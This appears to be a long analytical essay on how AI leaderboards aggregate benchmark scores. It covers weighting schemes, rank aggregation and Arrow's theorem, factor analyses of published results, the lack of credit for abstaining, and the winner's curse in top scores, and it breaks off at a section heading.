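| Model A | 70 | 60 | 45 | **58.3** | 43.9 |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | 33 | 57.7 | **46.6** |

Model A leads on raw averages and model B on normalised ones, which rescale each test so that random guessing scores 0. The models tie on the four-option test, but B leads by 10 points on the two-option test and trails by 12 on the third. The raw average counts all points equally, so A's 12-point lead outweighs B's 10. Normalising doubles every point on the two-option test, which raises B's lead there to 20, enough to put B ahead overall.

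In general, the combined score is

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a model's score on one test and each w is that test's weight. In the example, B leads whenever the two-option test's weight is more than 1.2 times the written test's. The ratio is 1 for raw averages and 2 for normalised ones. Both are reasonable conventions, and no fact about the two models settles which is right.

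The right ratio depends on what the model is for. Someone who wants letters drafted should probably choose A, which is 12 points better on the written test, but neither average shows that. B would also average 46.6 if it had scored 46.6 on every test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers a setting in which users can request weights from a permitted set when they compare models. The benchmark leaderboards described so far rank models by one set of weights for everybody.

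### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

When a leaderboard gives two tests equal weight, the ranking can still depend mostly on the test with the more widely spread scores. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on one test and 3 on the other, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, their plain average has a correlation of 0.98 with the first test and 0.20 with the second.

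A saturated test still takes up a column, but it has little effect on the ranking because its scores have little spread. Scores on QIMMA's poetry benchmark, by contrast, vary so widely that this one column could decide which model ranks first.

A board could divide each test's scores by their spread, but this would magnify the small differences on a saturated test, many of which are probably noise, until they counted as much as real differences on other tests. The weights would also change whenever a model joined, because the spread depends on which models are on the board.

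Near-duplicate tests cause a related problem. If the suite in the example gained a close copy of the two-option test, and each model scored the same on the copy as on the original, the raw averages would become 61.3 for A and 63.3 for B. B would take the lead without having shown any new ability. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes that similar tests share their weight. The designer first chooses a measure of how different any two tests are, and a formula then gives less weight to tests that have many similar tests around them.

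Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that requiring a group of near-copies to weigh exactly what the original did can give almost identical tests very different weights. Suppose one test stands alone and three others are near-copies of each other, so that the three share half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each gets one sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the same rule applies inside the group, so the third gets one quarter and the other two get one eighth each. The third then counts twice as much as either of the others, although all three are still almost identical. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore adopt a weaker rule, under which adding a near-copy should barely change the weights of tests far away from it.

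The method needs a measure of how much the tests differ from one another, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave that choice to the designer, so the arbitrary choice is now the measure rather than the weights. Equal weights also imply that the tests are all equally different, all alike or arranged symmetrically, which few leaderboard designers would claim of a suite with several school-exam benchmarks.

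The labels on tests are a poor guide to how different the tests are. *BenchScope* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.04 between the number of task categories a benchmark claims and a measure of how many independent signals its results contain. The paper cautions that its sample of 12 benchmarks is too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

### Missing results

Comparing averages also assumes that every model took every test. Suppose one model scores 90 and 60 on two tests and never takes the third and hardest, while a rival scores 92, 62 and 32. Averaging only the available scores gives the first model 75 and the rival 62, although the rival did better on both tests they share. Counting the missing score as zero gives the first model 50, which is too low unless it would have scored zero on the third test. Dropping the hard test for everyone puts the two in the right order but discards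 the rival's score on it.

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) uses ranks to handle missing test results. If two models have been ranked on a test and a third has no result, the third could have come first, second or last. For each test, the method considers every complete ranking that agrees with the known results and records how often each model beats each of the others. Two models with no result on the test get even odds against each other. The method then adds up these frequencies over all tests and ranks the models by their totals.

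Himmi and colleagues tried the method on several suites, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of English language-understanding tests. They deleted results at random and checked how closely each method's ranking matched the one it gave on complete data. With 5 to 40 per cent of results missing, the correlation between the two rankings was more than 0.1 higher for their method than for averaging the remaining results.

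Missing results are seldom random, though. Developers may skip a test because it is expensive or because they expect to do badly on it. This method places an untested model, on average, in the middle of the field, which overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. The problem affects comparisons that developers assemble from several boards, but not a board that runs every test itself, as the Open LLM Leaderboard did.

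### Averaging ranks

Ranks also seem to solve the problem of scale. Doubling every score on a test changes the average score but not the order of the models on that test. A board can therefore rank the models on each test and sort them by mean rank, where lower is better. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. The HELM framework at first used mean win rate, which is the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over tests. It produces the same order as mean rank as long as no models tie.

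Converting scores to ranks discards information. *Absolute Ranking* (2024) points out, for optimisation algorithms, that neighbours in a ranking are always one place apart, whatever the gap between their scores. A lead of 0.1 points therefore counts as much as a lead of 30.

Mean ranks can also reverse the order of two models when other models join the board, even if the two models' own scores stay the same. Suppose A beats B on two tests of three. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, a mean of 1.33, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, a mean of 1.67, so A leads. Then models C and D join. They finish third and fourth on the first two tests and between B and A on the last one. A's rank on the last test drops from 2 to 4, which raises its mean to 2, while B's mean stays at 1.67, so B now leads.

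| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1.67** |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Model D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although nobody has retested A or B and A still beats B on two of the three tests. The newcomers finished far from the top, and they changed the order only because they placed between B and A on the one test A lost, which made that loss look three times as large.

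Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same thing in HELM's published results on MMLU. They ranked 15 models on high-school world history by accuracy, speed and brevity of output, then averaged the three ranks. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which finished last, Claude fell below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Reversals should be rarer on a board that ranks only by accuracy, because their three criteria conflict, with fast models often less accurate. But live boards add models constantly, so even uncommon reversals have many chances to happen.

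### Arrow's theorem

A different way of combining the ranks would not remove the difficulty altogether. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a short list of modest requirements. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for leaderboards, with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. With at least three tests and three models, no method that uses only the rankings can satisfy all of these:

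- It accepts any combination of rankings that the tests might produce, and always returns a consistent overall order.
- If every test places one model above another, so does the overall order.
- No single test decides the overall order regardless of the rest.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two, and not on which other models are present.

Mean rank satisfies the first three but fails the last, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. C and D changed whether A ranked above B, even though they have no bearing on which of the two is better.

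A leaderboard could satisfy that condition by comparing models in pairs and favoring the one that wins on most tests. But this violates the first condition, because the results can form a cycle. On MMLU's formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues show that GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three criteria, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. No ranking of the three models is consistent with all these results. A search through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

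The theorem covers every conceivable combination of rankings, but real tests produce only some of them. Majority voting never produces a cycle if, for instance, the models can be put in an order where each criterion ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and criteria in the HELM data, and in 1,426 of them, or 41 per cent, all 57 subjects had this structure. Voting can also avoid cycles without this structure, so the remaining 59 per cent didn't necessarily contain them. A leaderboard's operators can run the same check on their own data before they adopt majority voting, though a new model could break the pattern later.

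The theorem doesn't apply to average scores, because averaging uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. Adding C and D can't change the order of A and B on average score, since it doesn't change either model's scores. But a board that averages has to assume that points on different tests are comparable, so that a 10-point gain on a two-option test makes up for a 10-point loss in writing. Economists have long argued about whether one person's gain in welfare can offset another's loss, and Zhang and Hardt extend the objection to benchmarks. Scoring every test from 0 to 100 doesn't make the points comparable. If points are easier to gain on one test than on another, the average rewards developers for working on the easier one.

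A model's mean rank depends on which other models are on the board, and its mean score depends on how much someone has chosen to count a point on one test relative to a point on another. For a live board, I expect mean scores to be easier to defend, at least when all the tests report a percentage of correct answers, because the board can publish these weights and keep them fixed.

### Diverse suites and unstable rankings

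Arrow's theorem doesn't show how large these problems are in practice, and it doesn't apply to average scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of existing suites. Diversity is how much the tests differ in their ranking of the models. It is 0 if all tests produce the same ranking and 1 if the rankings look random. Sensitivity is the most that the overall ranking could shift because of changes that ought not to matter.

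For suites that average scores, the irrelevant change is to replace part of a test's answer key with random answers. This narrows the gaps between models' scores on that test but should not change their order. Shrinking those gaps to a tenth has the same effect on the overall ranking as cutting the test's weight to a tenth. Sensitivity for these suites is therefore how far the ranking can move when an opponent picks the weights.

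For suites that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models among themselves, then added whichever weaker models changed that order most. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024) provides both measures as a software package.

Three of the seven suites that average scores show the pattern:

| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the list |
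|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version (top 100 models) | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |

Diversity correlated with the share of swapped pairs at 0.96 across the score-averaging suites and at 0.61 across the eleven win-rate suites. In more than half of the win-rate suites, adding weak models could move a top model by at least half the length of the top group. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a suite can become more diverse only by becoming less stable. They also plotted two artificial suites, one with identical tests and one with random scores, and no real suite did clearly better than a mixture of the two. The fitted lines include these artificial suites. If the correlations do too, they look stronger than they would for the real suites alone.

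Part of the trade-off is nearly a matter of logic. If all tests agree on the order, no choice of weights can change it, and the more they disagree, the more the weights matter. The size of the effect is less certain, because in the main calculation the opponent can give one test a hundred times the weight of another, which nearly deletes some tests. A milder version keeps at least half of each test's answers, so that no weight is more than double another. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 13 per cent of pairs of models still swapped order under this limit, and one model moved by 45 per cent of the list, or about 45 places. The milder version's results seem more useful, since two sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of two about how much a test should count.

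The diversity measure also can't distinguish noise from real differences in what the tests assess. The top 100 models out of thousands have similar scores, so chance alone will change their order from one test to the next. Some of the leaderboard's diversity of 0.82 probably comes from this noise.

### Ranking by voting rules

Several researchers have proposed replacing the average with a voting rule. In *What are the best systems?* (2022), Colombo, Noiry and colleagues start from the Kemeny consensus, the overall order that contradicts the tests' rankings on the fewest pairs of models. Computing it can take too long when there are many models, so they approximate it with the Borda count.

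In one simulation, 20 systems with a known true order took 20 tests, and the team reversed the order on some of them. In three settings, the plain average went badly wrong after 2, 3 and 5 reversed tests, while the best rank-based method withstood 10 or 11. This overstates the general advantage of ranks, because the simulation's formulas usually give the reversed tests a wider spread of scores than the sound ones, and the plain average fails partly because of that difference in spread.

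The choice of method mattered less on real scores. On GLUE, the rankings of 105 systems by Borda count and by average had a correlation of 0.92. The same system came first under both methods on GLUE, on SuperGLUE and on XTREME, a multilingual suite. Some lower-ranked systems moved more, such as the one on XTREME that came third by average and sixth by Borda count.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight voting rules and lets the user choose. Plurality counts only first places. The Copeland rule takes the number of rivals a model beats by majority and subtracts the number that beat it. The Dowdall rule gives a full point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, which rewards a model for excelling at something. On GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places under some rules, because people came first on several tests and did less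 well on others. On SuperGLUE, three of the five voting rules compared produced a different winner than averaging did.

They also counted how often a newcomer reversed the order of two models already on the board. In each of 50 runs, they started with two random systems and added the others one by one. On GLUE, which had 30 systems, there were about 8 reversals per run under the Borda count, 9 under Dowdall, 3 under Copeland and none under the average. Plurality had another drawback, since it left 25 of the 30 systems tied.

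*Vote'n'Rank* can also give each group of similar tests an equal share of the vote, regardless of its size. This handles near-duplicates more simply than a map of distances, if people agree on the groups.

The best argument for ranks may be that they are harder to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to move a given model to first place, assuming that training on a test produces a perfect score. They did this for every model in two sets of published results and took the median.

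| Method | MMLU on HELM (57 subjects, 22 models) | BBH on the Open LLM Leaderboard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A model can reach a high average with a few perfect scores on tests where it was weak, but to reach a high win rate it must overtake its rivals on almost every test. However, the median model in a field of 4,507 is unlikely to win, and the contenders matter more. Of the 22 models on MMLU, a developer could put three (14 per cent) first under the mean by training on five subjects or fewer, but only one (5 per cent) under mean win rate, and that one must already be the leader. This difference is in the same direction as the difference between the medians, but it rests on two models.

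HELM adopted mean win rate because its tests used different kinds of score, which made averaging the scores questionable. Its 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, went back to mean scores because, according to Gordienko and colleagues, win rates depended on which models were compared and reacted too strongly to small differences in score.

### The case for the average

The objections so far assume that tests disagree for reasons that matter. Suppose instead that one general ability drives most scores. Each score is then the sum of three parts: how easy the test is, how able the model is, and an error specific to that model on that test. The test's easiness is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they largely cancel when the board averages many tests, leaving a good estimate of ability.

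Averaging many tests can make a ranking much more reliable. Suppose one model is truly 3 points better than another on every test, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single test ranks the better model first 66 per cent of the time, and the average of 14 tests does so 94 per cent of the time. Counting which model wins more of the 14 tests, with a coin toss for ties, gets the order right 89 per cent of the time, because it ignores the size of each win. Under these assumptions, the plain average makes the best use of the data, while voting rules are more robust but less precise.

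A general ability would also reduce most of the earlier problems. If the tests rank models in broadly the same order, any sensible weights produce nearly the same ranking, a duplicated test does little harm, and majority votes rarely produce cycles. The argument that points on different tests aren't comparable is also much weaker, since each test is then a rough measure of the same thing.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that one common factor accounts for 67.1 per cent of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks, but only 32.0 per cent across individual tasks. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that averaging hides independent abilities. However, single tasks are also noisier than whole benchmarks, which would lower the figure even if there were no independent abilities to hide.

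The defence also requires the errors to be independent. If a board scores all its multiple-choice tests by a method that suits base models better than chat models, the same error affects all those scores, and adding more tests of that kind won't remove it. Questions leaked from several of the board's tests have a similar effect. *Position* (2026) recommends checking a claimed overall lead against the leader's win rate on individual tasks. A low win rate is a useful warning, but it may mean either that the tasks conflict or that the model is weak.

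Averaging cancels real strengths and weaknesses along with the noise. On a suite of 14 tests, model B's 12-point deficit in writing would lower its average by less than one point.

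## Reanalyses of published scores: what the average conceals

The argument for a plain average rests on the assumption that one general ability drives most of a model's scores. Several researchers have tested this on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which published scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. The scores largely rise and fall together, but small changes to the set of benchmarks can still change which model ranks first.

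### One factor, and what it measures

*BenchScope* reports that a single weighted sum of the six scores captures 75.6 per cent of the variation between models. All 15 pairs of benchmarks correlate positively, but the rank correlation is 0.96 for BBH and MMLU-Pro and only 0.32 for IFEval and MuSR. The paper summarises these relationships as an "effective dimensionality" of 1.7. To calculate this, it splits the variation into uncorrelated components, squares each component's share, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. The result would be 1 if a single component accounted for all the variation and 6 if six components had equal shares.

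Other collections of scores show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70 per cent, with signs of two smaller factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, which isn't one of the five. That figure is uncertain too, since some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models.

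The number of factors also depends on the method used to choose it. On a set of economic benchmarks, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) kept one factor based on a test that compares the data with random numbers, while a criterion that rewards closeness of fit selected four.

None of this shows what the common factor is. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined whether it might simply be the size of the model. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Kearns worked with the separate tasks inside BBH, not the six benchmark scores, and used the 4,395 models that had complete results on 19 tasks. The basic statistical model is

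x = Lf + e

where x is a model's list of task scores, f its levels on a few hidden abilities, L the "loadings", or how strongly each task depends on each ability, and e an error specific to the task. Kearns allowed five hidden abilities. One of them explained 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks share, and it had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks.

Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tend to score higher on this factor, and size accounts for about 47 per cent of the differences between models' factor scores. Kearns also predicted each task score from size alone and correlated the prediction errors. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains. *BenchScope* found the same pattern in the six benchmark scores of 3,502 models of known size. After it controlled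 for size, all 15 pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, although the correlation between MATH and MuSR fell from about 0.5 to 0.32.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusory stand-in for the language models' size. The evidence comes from a second statistical model, which includes size and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. It produced three main factors, which account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. The first covers tasks such as counting objects, the second includes sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third involves keeping track of objects through a series of swaps.

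However, the thesis also reports a version with the curve but without size, and its factors split almost identically, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve, rather than size, apparently broke up the general factor. The new model predicted unseen tasks somewhat better than an older method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Size is clearly part of the general factor, but Kearns's results don't show that it is the whole factor.

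### Dropping and reweighting benchmarks

If one factor dominates, ranking models by that factor should give much the same order as ranking them by average score. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) checked this using methods developed for testing people. On the raw scores of the leaderboard's second version, the two rankings differed little, and mostly in the middle of the table. BBH and MMLU-Pro measured almost nothing but the common factor, while MuSR, MATH and IFEval had the most variation that the factor did not explain. For a rough comparison, the plain average does about as well as a more elaborate method.

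First place is much less secure. *BenchScope* recalculated the ranking with fewer benchmarks and with 10,000 sets of random weights:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop MMLU-Pro | The leader falls to fourth; nine of the top ten stay there; about 97% of pairs of models keep their order |
| Keep only IFEval, MATH and MuSR | Five of the top ten stay there; about 92% of pairs keep their order |
| Random weights close to equal | Another model leads in 12% of trials |
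| Random weights, any split equally likely | Another model leads in 38% of trials; 23 different models lead at least once |

The percentages of pairs follow from the paper's rank correlations. The third row changes the weights mildly, with each typically staying within about 5 percentage points of an equal share (16.7 per cent). In the last row, the heaviest benchmark gets about 41 per cent of the weight on average, which reasonably represents the priorities of someone with one main use in mind.

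Removing MMLU-Pro changes which model ranks first, even though the benchmark nearly duplicates BBH. The two have a correlation of 0.96 across thousands of models, but that still allows differences of a few points between any two models, and the averages at the top are close. Another 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, though 100 places is only about 2 per cent of the list.

The model that ranks first under equal weights ranks 441st on MATH, which is still in the top tenth. Someone who chooses it for mathematics because it leads the board passes over 440 models that scored higher on MATH, the only column relevant to that use.

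The average also describes the strongest models less well than those just below them. *BenchScope* sorted the models by average score and computed the effective dimensionality for 500 at a time. It was 1.40 in the upper middle of the list and 2.52 at the top. Among models with similar averages, higher scores on some tests must be offset by lower scores on others, which raises the figure, but this is also true in the middle of the list. *BenchScope* attributes the difference to leading developers training for different things, such as reasoning or following instructions.

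Another of the paper's results is harder to rely on. In a subset of 188 models, those that did well on MATH tended to do badly on MuSR (r = −0.64). If two tests correlate at r, no average with positive weights can correlate with both above √((1 + r)/2), which is 0.42 here. An average of these two would be a poor guide to either. But across the whole leaderboard the two correlate positively, even among models of a given size. *BenchScope* describes the 188 as all the models with public scores for each subtask, yet Kearns collected BBH subtask scores for 4,395. The selection of those 188 may well explain the conflict.

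Changes of this kind barely affect some rankings. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks that require software tools, using the average of nine measures. It also tests the ranking by dropping each measure in turn and by combining the measures in other ways. The same three models always came top, and the lowest rank correlation, 0.974, corresponds to one swapped pair of models out of 78. However, all nine measures describe the same kind of work, and the scores of 13 models are less closely packed than those of 4,576. *ReLE* (2026), which tests Chinese models on a broad range of abilities, reports large changes of rank when the weights favour general, professional or reasoning tasks.

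### Arena's ranking by type of request

On a voting leaderboard, the weight of each topic depends on how often visitors ask about it. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes that Arena collected on 53 models from April to July 2025. They used language models to sort the requests into 53 categories, corrected the groups by hand and ranked the models within each. About 30 per cent of the requests concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79 per cent of those.

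In most fields, the rankings were similar to the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, applied engineering, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), building web pages (0.70) and quick factual questions (0.76).

Some models ranked much higher or lower in a single category than they did overall. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. The largest drop was 16 places, by kimi-k2-0711-preview on political and historical disputes, though it had few votes there.

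Part of this must be chance. With 53 models and 53 categories, the average model has only about 70 decided votes in each category, so its win rate has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12 points either way. Jung and colleagues also ranked by win rate, which, unlike the Bradley–Terry model, doesn't correct for the strength of opponents. Neither problem plausibly explains the mathematics result, because minimax-m1 won 82 per cent of its decided votes, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

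Even a ranking for mathematics alone reflects voters' preferences as well as accuracy. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to questions with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 pairs of answers on which both checkers agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74 per cent of the time. When both were right, voters preferred one in 56 per cent of cases, apparently for its style. Ranked by accuracy, minimax-m1 came fourth.

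Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users choose categories, weight them by their own priorities and read sample requests. The resulting ranking is closer to what a user with one task needs than the overall rank is, if the chosen categories contain enough votes.

### No credit for "I don't know"

Separate columns don't help users tell wrong answers from unanswered questions if a benchmark scores both as zero. Most do, although a wrong answer can do more damage than no answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed the scoring of ten influential benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", including all six on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, and a fair answer with invented facts 5 or 6.

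Guessing raises a model's expected score under such rules, because an answer with probability p of being right is worth p points on average and an abstention is worth 0. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. Model A responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets a quarter of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Raw score | Normalised score | Score with 1 point off per error |
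|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 46.7 | **60** |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 0 | **70** | **60** | 40 |

B ranks higher than A, although it can answer no more questions without guessing and gives 30 wrong answers. Normalising, which is supposed to correct for guessing, makes A's position worse. It lowers B's score to 60, the share of questions B can answer without guessing, but also deducts points from A for guesses A never made.

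The Open LLM Leaderboard's multiple-choice tests don't produce this result, but only because they don't measure the difference between A and B. The leaderboard always takes the most probable option as the model's answer, so A can't abstain and would score about the same as B. On tests where models write their answers, A would score lower than B.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected value of answering is then

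p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 costs one point per error, as in the table's last column, and reverses the ranking. A threshold of 0.75 costs three points (the paper misprints this as two) and would leave B with −20.

The review covers the scoring rules and doesn't rescore any models, so it can't be used to work out how many places a cautious model loses on a real leaderboard. It also can't establish that developers train models to guess because of these leaderboards, though the incentive is clear enough.

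### Safety and smaller languages

HELM includes a benchmark, BBQ, that rewards abstention. In one question, two people are seen running from an explosion, and the model has to choose which of them probably planted the bomb, given only their religions. The correct answer is that one can't tell. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, BBQ is on HELM's separate safety leaderboard, so a model that picks one of the two loses no points on the main leaderboard.

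The Open LLM Leaderboard's second version had no safety benchmark, so its average did not measure safety. Even when a suite includes one, the average can hide a large drop in safety. AraTrust, which tests safety and truthfulness, is one of seven benchmarks in the second Arabic suite, so a model that lost 21 points on it would lose only 3 on the average, and a moderate gain elsewhere would offset that.

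Averages over languages can hide weaknesses in the same way. *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* (2025) tested how well models translate text in images. Averaged over the paper's three language groups, Claude 3.7 scored 51.2 and GPT-4o scored 52.0. The two were also close on English, at 57.8 and 57.1, but on the group made up of Arabic, Russian and Hindi, Claude 3.7 scored 45.7 and GPT-4o scored 49.4, a gap of almost four points.

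The differences can be much larger for languages with little text to train on. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), the best model scored 75.4 on translation through such languages and the next best only 43.7. The same model led the overall average, so a reader who took the top model would have chosen well, but one who took the second, perhaps because it was cheaper, could not have seen from the ranks how far behind it was on these languages. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) describes a board that shows an average over all languages by default but lets users switch to a single language. This seems a sensible compromise, since readers in a hurry still see the average first.

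### The limits of a board's own data

A reanalysis can reweight a board's existing tests, but if none of them covers programming or safety, it can't show how models do in those areas. A common factor in the scores can also have causes other than ability. If a developer trained a model on leaked questions from all six benchmarks, all six scores would rise together, and the statistics would make the model appear to have more general ability.

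The choice of models matters as much. The Open LLM Leaderboard excluded closed models and listed many variants of the same few base models, so its 4,576 rows represent far fewer independent cases. Kearns describes an earlier study of the first version, in which Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models, cutting the number from 3,862 to 591. A general factor still accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, which suggests that near-copies didn't create it. But the second version stopped accepting models in March 2025, partly because its tests didn't cover newer reasoning skills, and its data can't show whether scores on those skills follow the same pattern.

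Published scores also can't show how a model would have done if the board had worded its prompts differently, so Song, An and colleagues (2026) ran new tests in *CreditAudit*. They gave models the same questions under several harmless variations of the instructions. The standard deviation of a model's average score across these variations ranged from 0.63 points for the steadiest model to 2.63 for the least steady.

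## Statistics of ranking: why the top score is usually too high

A leaderboard tests each model on a limited number of questions, and another set of equally good questions would give a somewhat different score. A high score can come from ability, luck or both, so the models at the top tend to include lucky ones, and the winner's score is usually too high even if nobody cheats. This effect is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder is often the one that most overestimated the amount of oil.

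### The best of ten equal models

Suppose a model would solve 79 per cent of all tasks of a certain kind, and a board tests it on 500 of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

A single model is about as likely to score too high as too low. Suppose ten models all have a true rate of 79 per cent and their errors are independent. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner would score about 81.8, or 2.8 points too high.

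The same calculation applies to a developer who tests N equally good variants of one model and publishes only the best:

| Number of models or variants | Excess of the best score, independent errors | Excess if errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Suppose a rival enters a single model whose true score is 2 points higher. With independent errors, a developer would beat the rival 22 per cent of the time with one entry and 65 per cent of the time with ten variants. Chatbot Arena has let developers test private variants, which are unreleased versions entered under hidden names.

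### Why correlated errors shrink the bias

In practice the errors are not independent, because all the models face the same 500 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every score goes up, which doesn't help any one model to win. Only the part of the error that is specific to each model can decide first place. If every pair of models has errors with a correlation of r, that part has a standard error of

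1.8 × √(1 − r)

and the winner's average excess shrinks by the same factor, as the last column of the table shows for r = 0.5.

A correlation of about 0.5 between two models' errors seems realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the difference between two models' scores has about the same variance as one model's score. If the two scores are equally noisy, independent errors would make the variance of the difference twice that of one score, so Wang's finding implies a correlation of about 0.5.

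The leading models may be more alike than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option MMLU questions on HELM. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often. The agreement rate measures which wrong answer the models choose, so it can't be converted into r, but it suggests the independent-error figures are too high for the top of a board.

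Some of the error in a model's score arises because the model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. In comparisons between two models, Wang found that this run-to-run noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Leaderboard operators can reduce it without writing new questions by running each model several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, averaging cuts the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

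### Estimating the winner's excess

The models on a real board differ in quality, so the size of the bias has to be estimated from the board's own data. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) does this by running many small versions of the board. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix 500 real software problems. Each entry combines a language model with an agent, a program that lets the model read and edit code. In February 2026 the board had 173 entries, and two agents using Claude 4.5 Opus shared first place with 79.2 per cent.

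The method draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and ranks all the entries on those tasks. The winner of this small board was probably lucky, and its score on all 500 tasks shows roughly how lucky. Xu and colleagues repeat the draw 5,000 times, average the winner's excess and scale it down, because a small board is noisier than the full one:

correction = √(268 / 500) × average excess in the small boards

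They do the same for second place, third place and so on, so each correction applies to a rank, regardless of which model holds it. Every draw keeps all the entries' results on a task together, which preserves the correlation between entries.

The usual version of this method, the bootstrap, would draw 500 tasks each time. But the leader's lead on the original 500 is partly luck, and drawing 500 again counts all of it as real, so first place looks more settled than it is. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, which makes small leads matter less, but drawing too few would also hide real differences. Xu and colleagues chose 268 (500 to the power of 0.9) as a compromise before they looked at the results.

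On SWE-bench Verified, the correction is 1.12 points for first place alone and 0.90 when averaged over the two tied leaders, which lowers their scores to 78.3. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90. Those seven may still reflect real improvements, because the previous record was probably too high as well. A better test is to compare the increases with the standard error of the difference between two entries, which is about 1.8 points by Wang's rule. The median increase was 0.8 points, less than half of that.

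### Rank intervals and tiers

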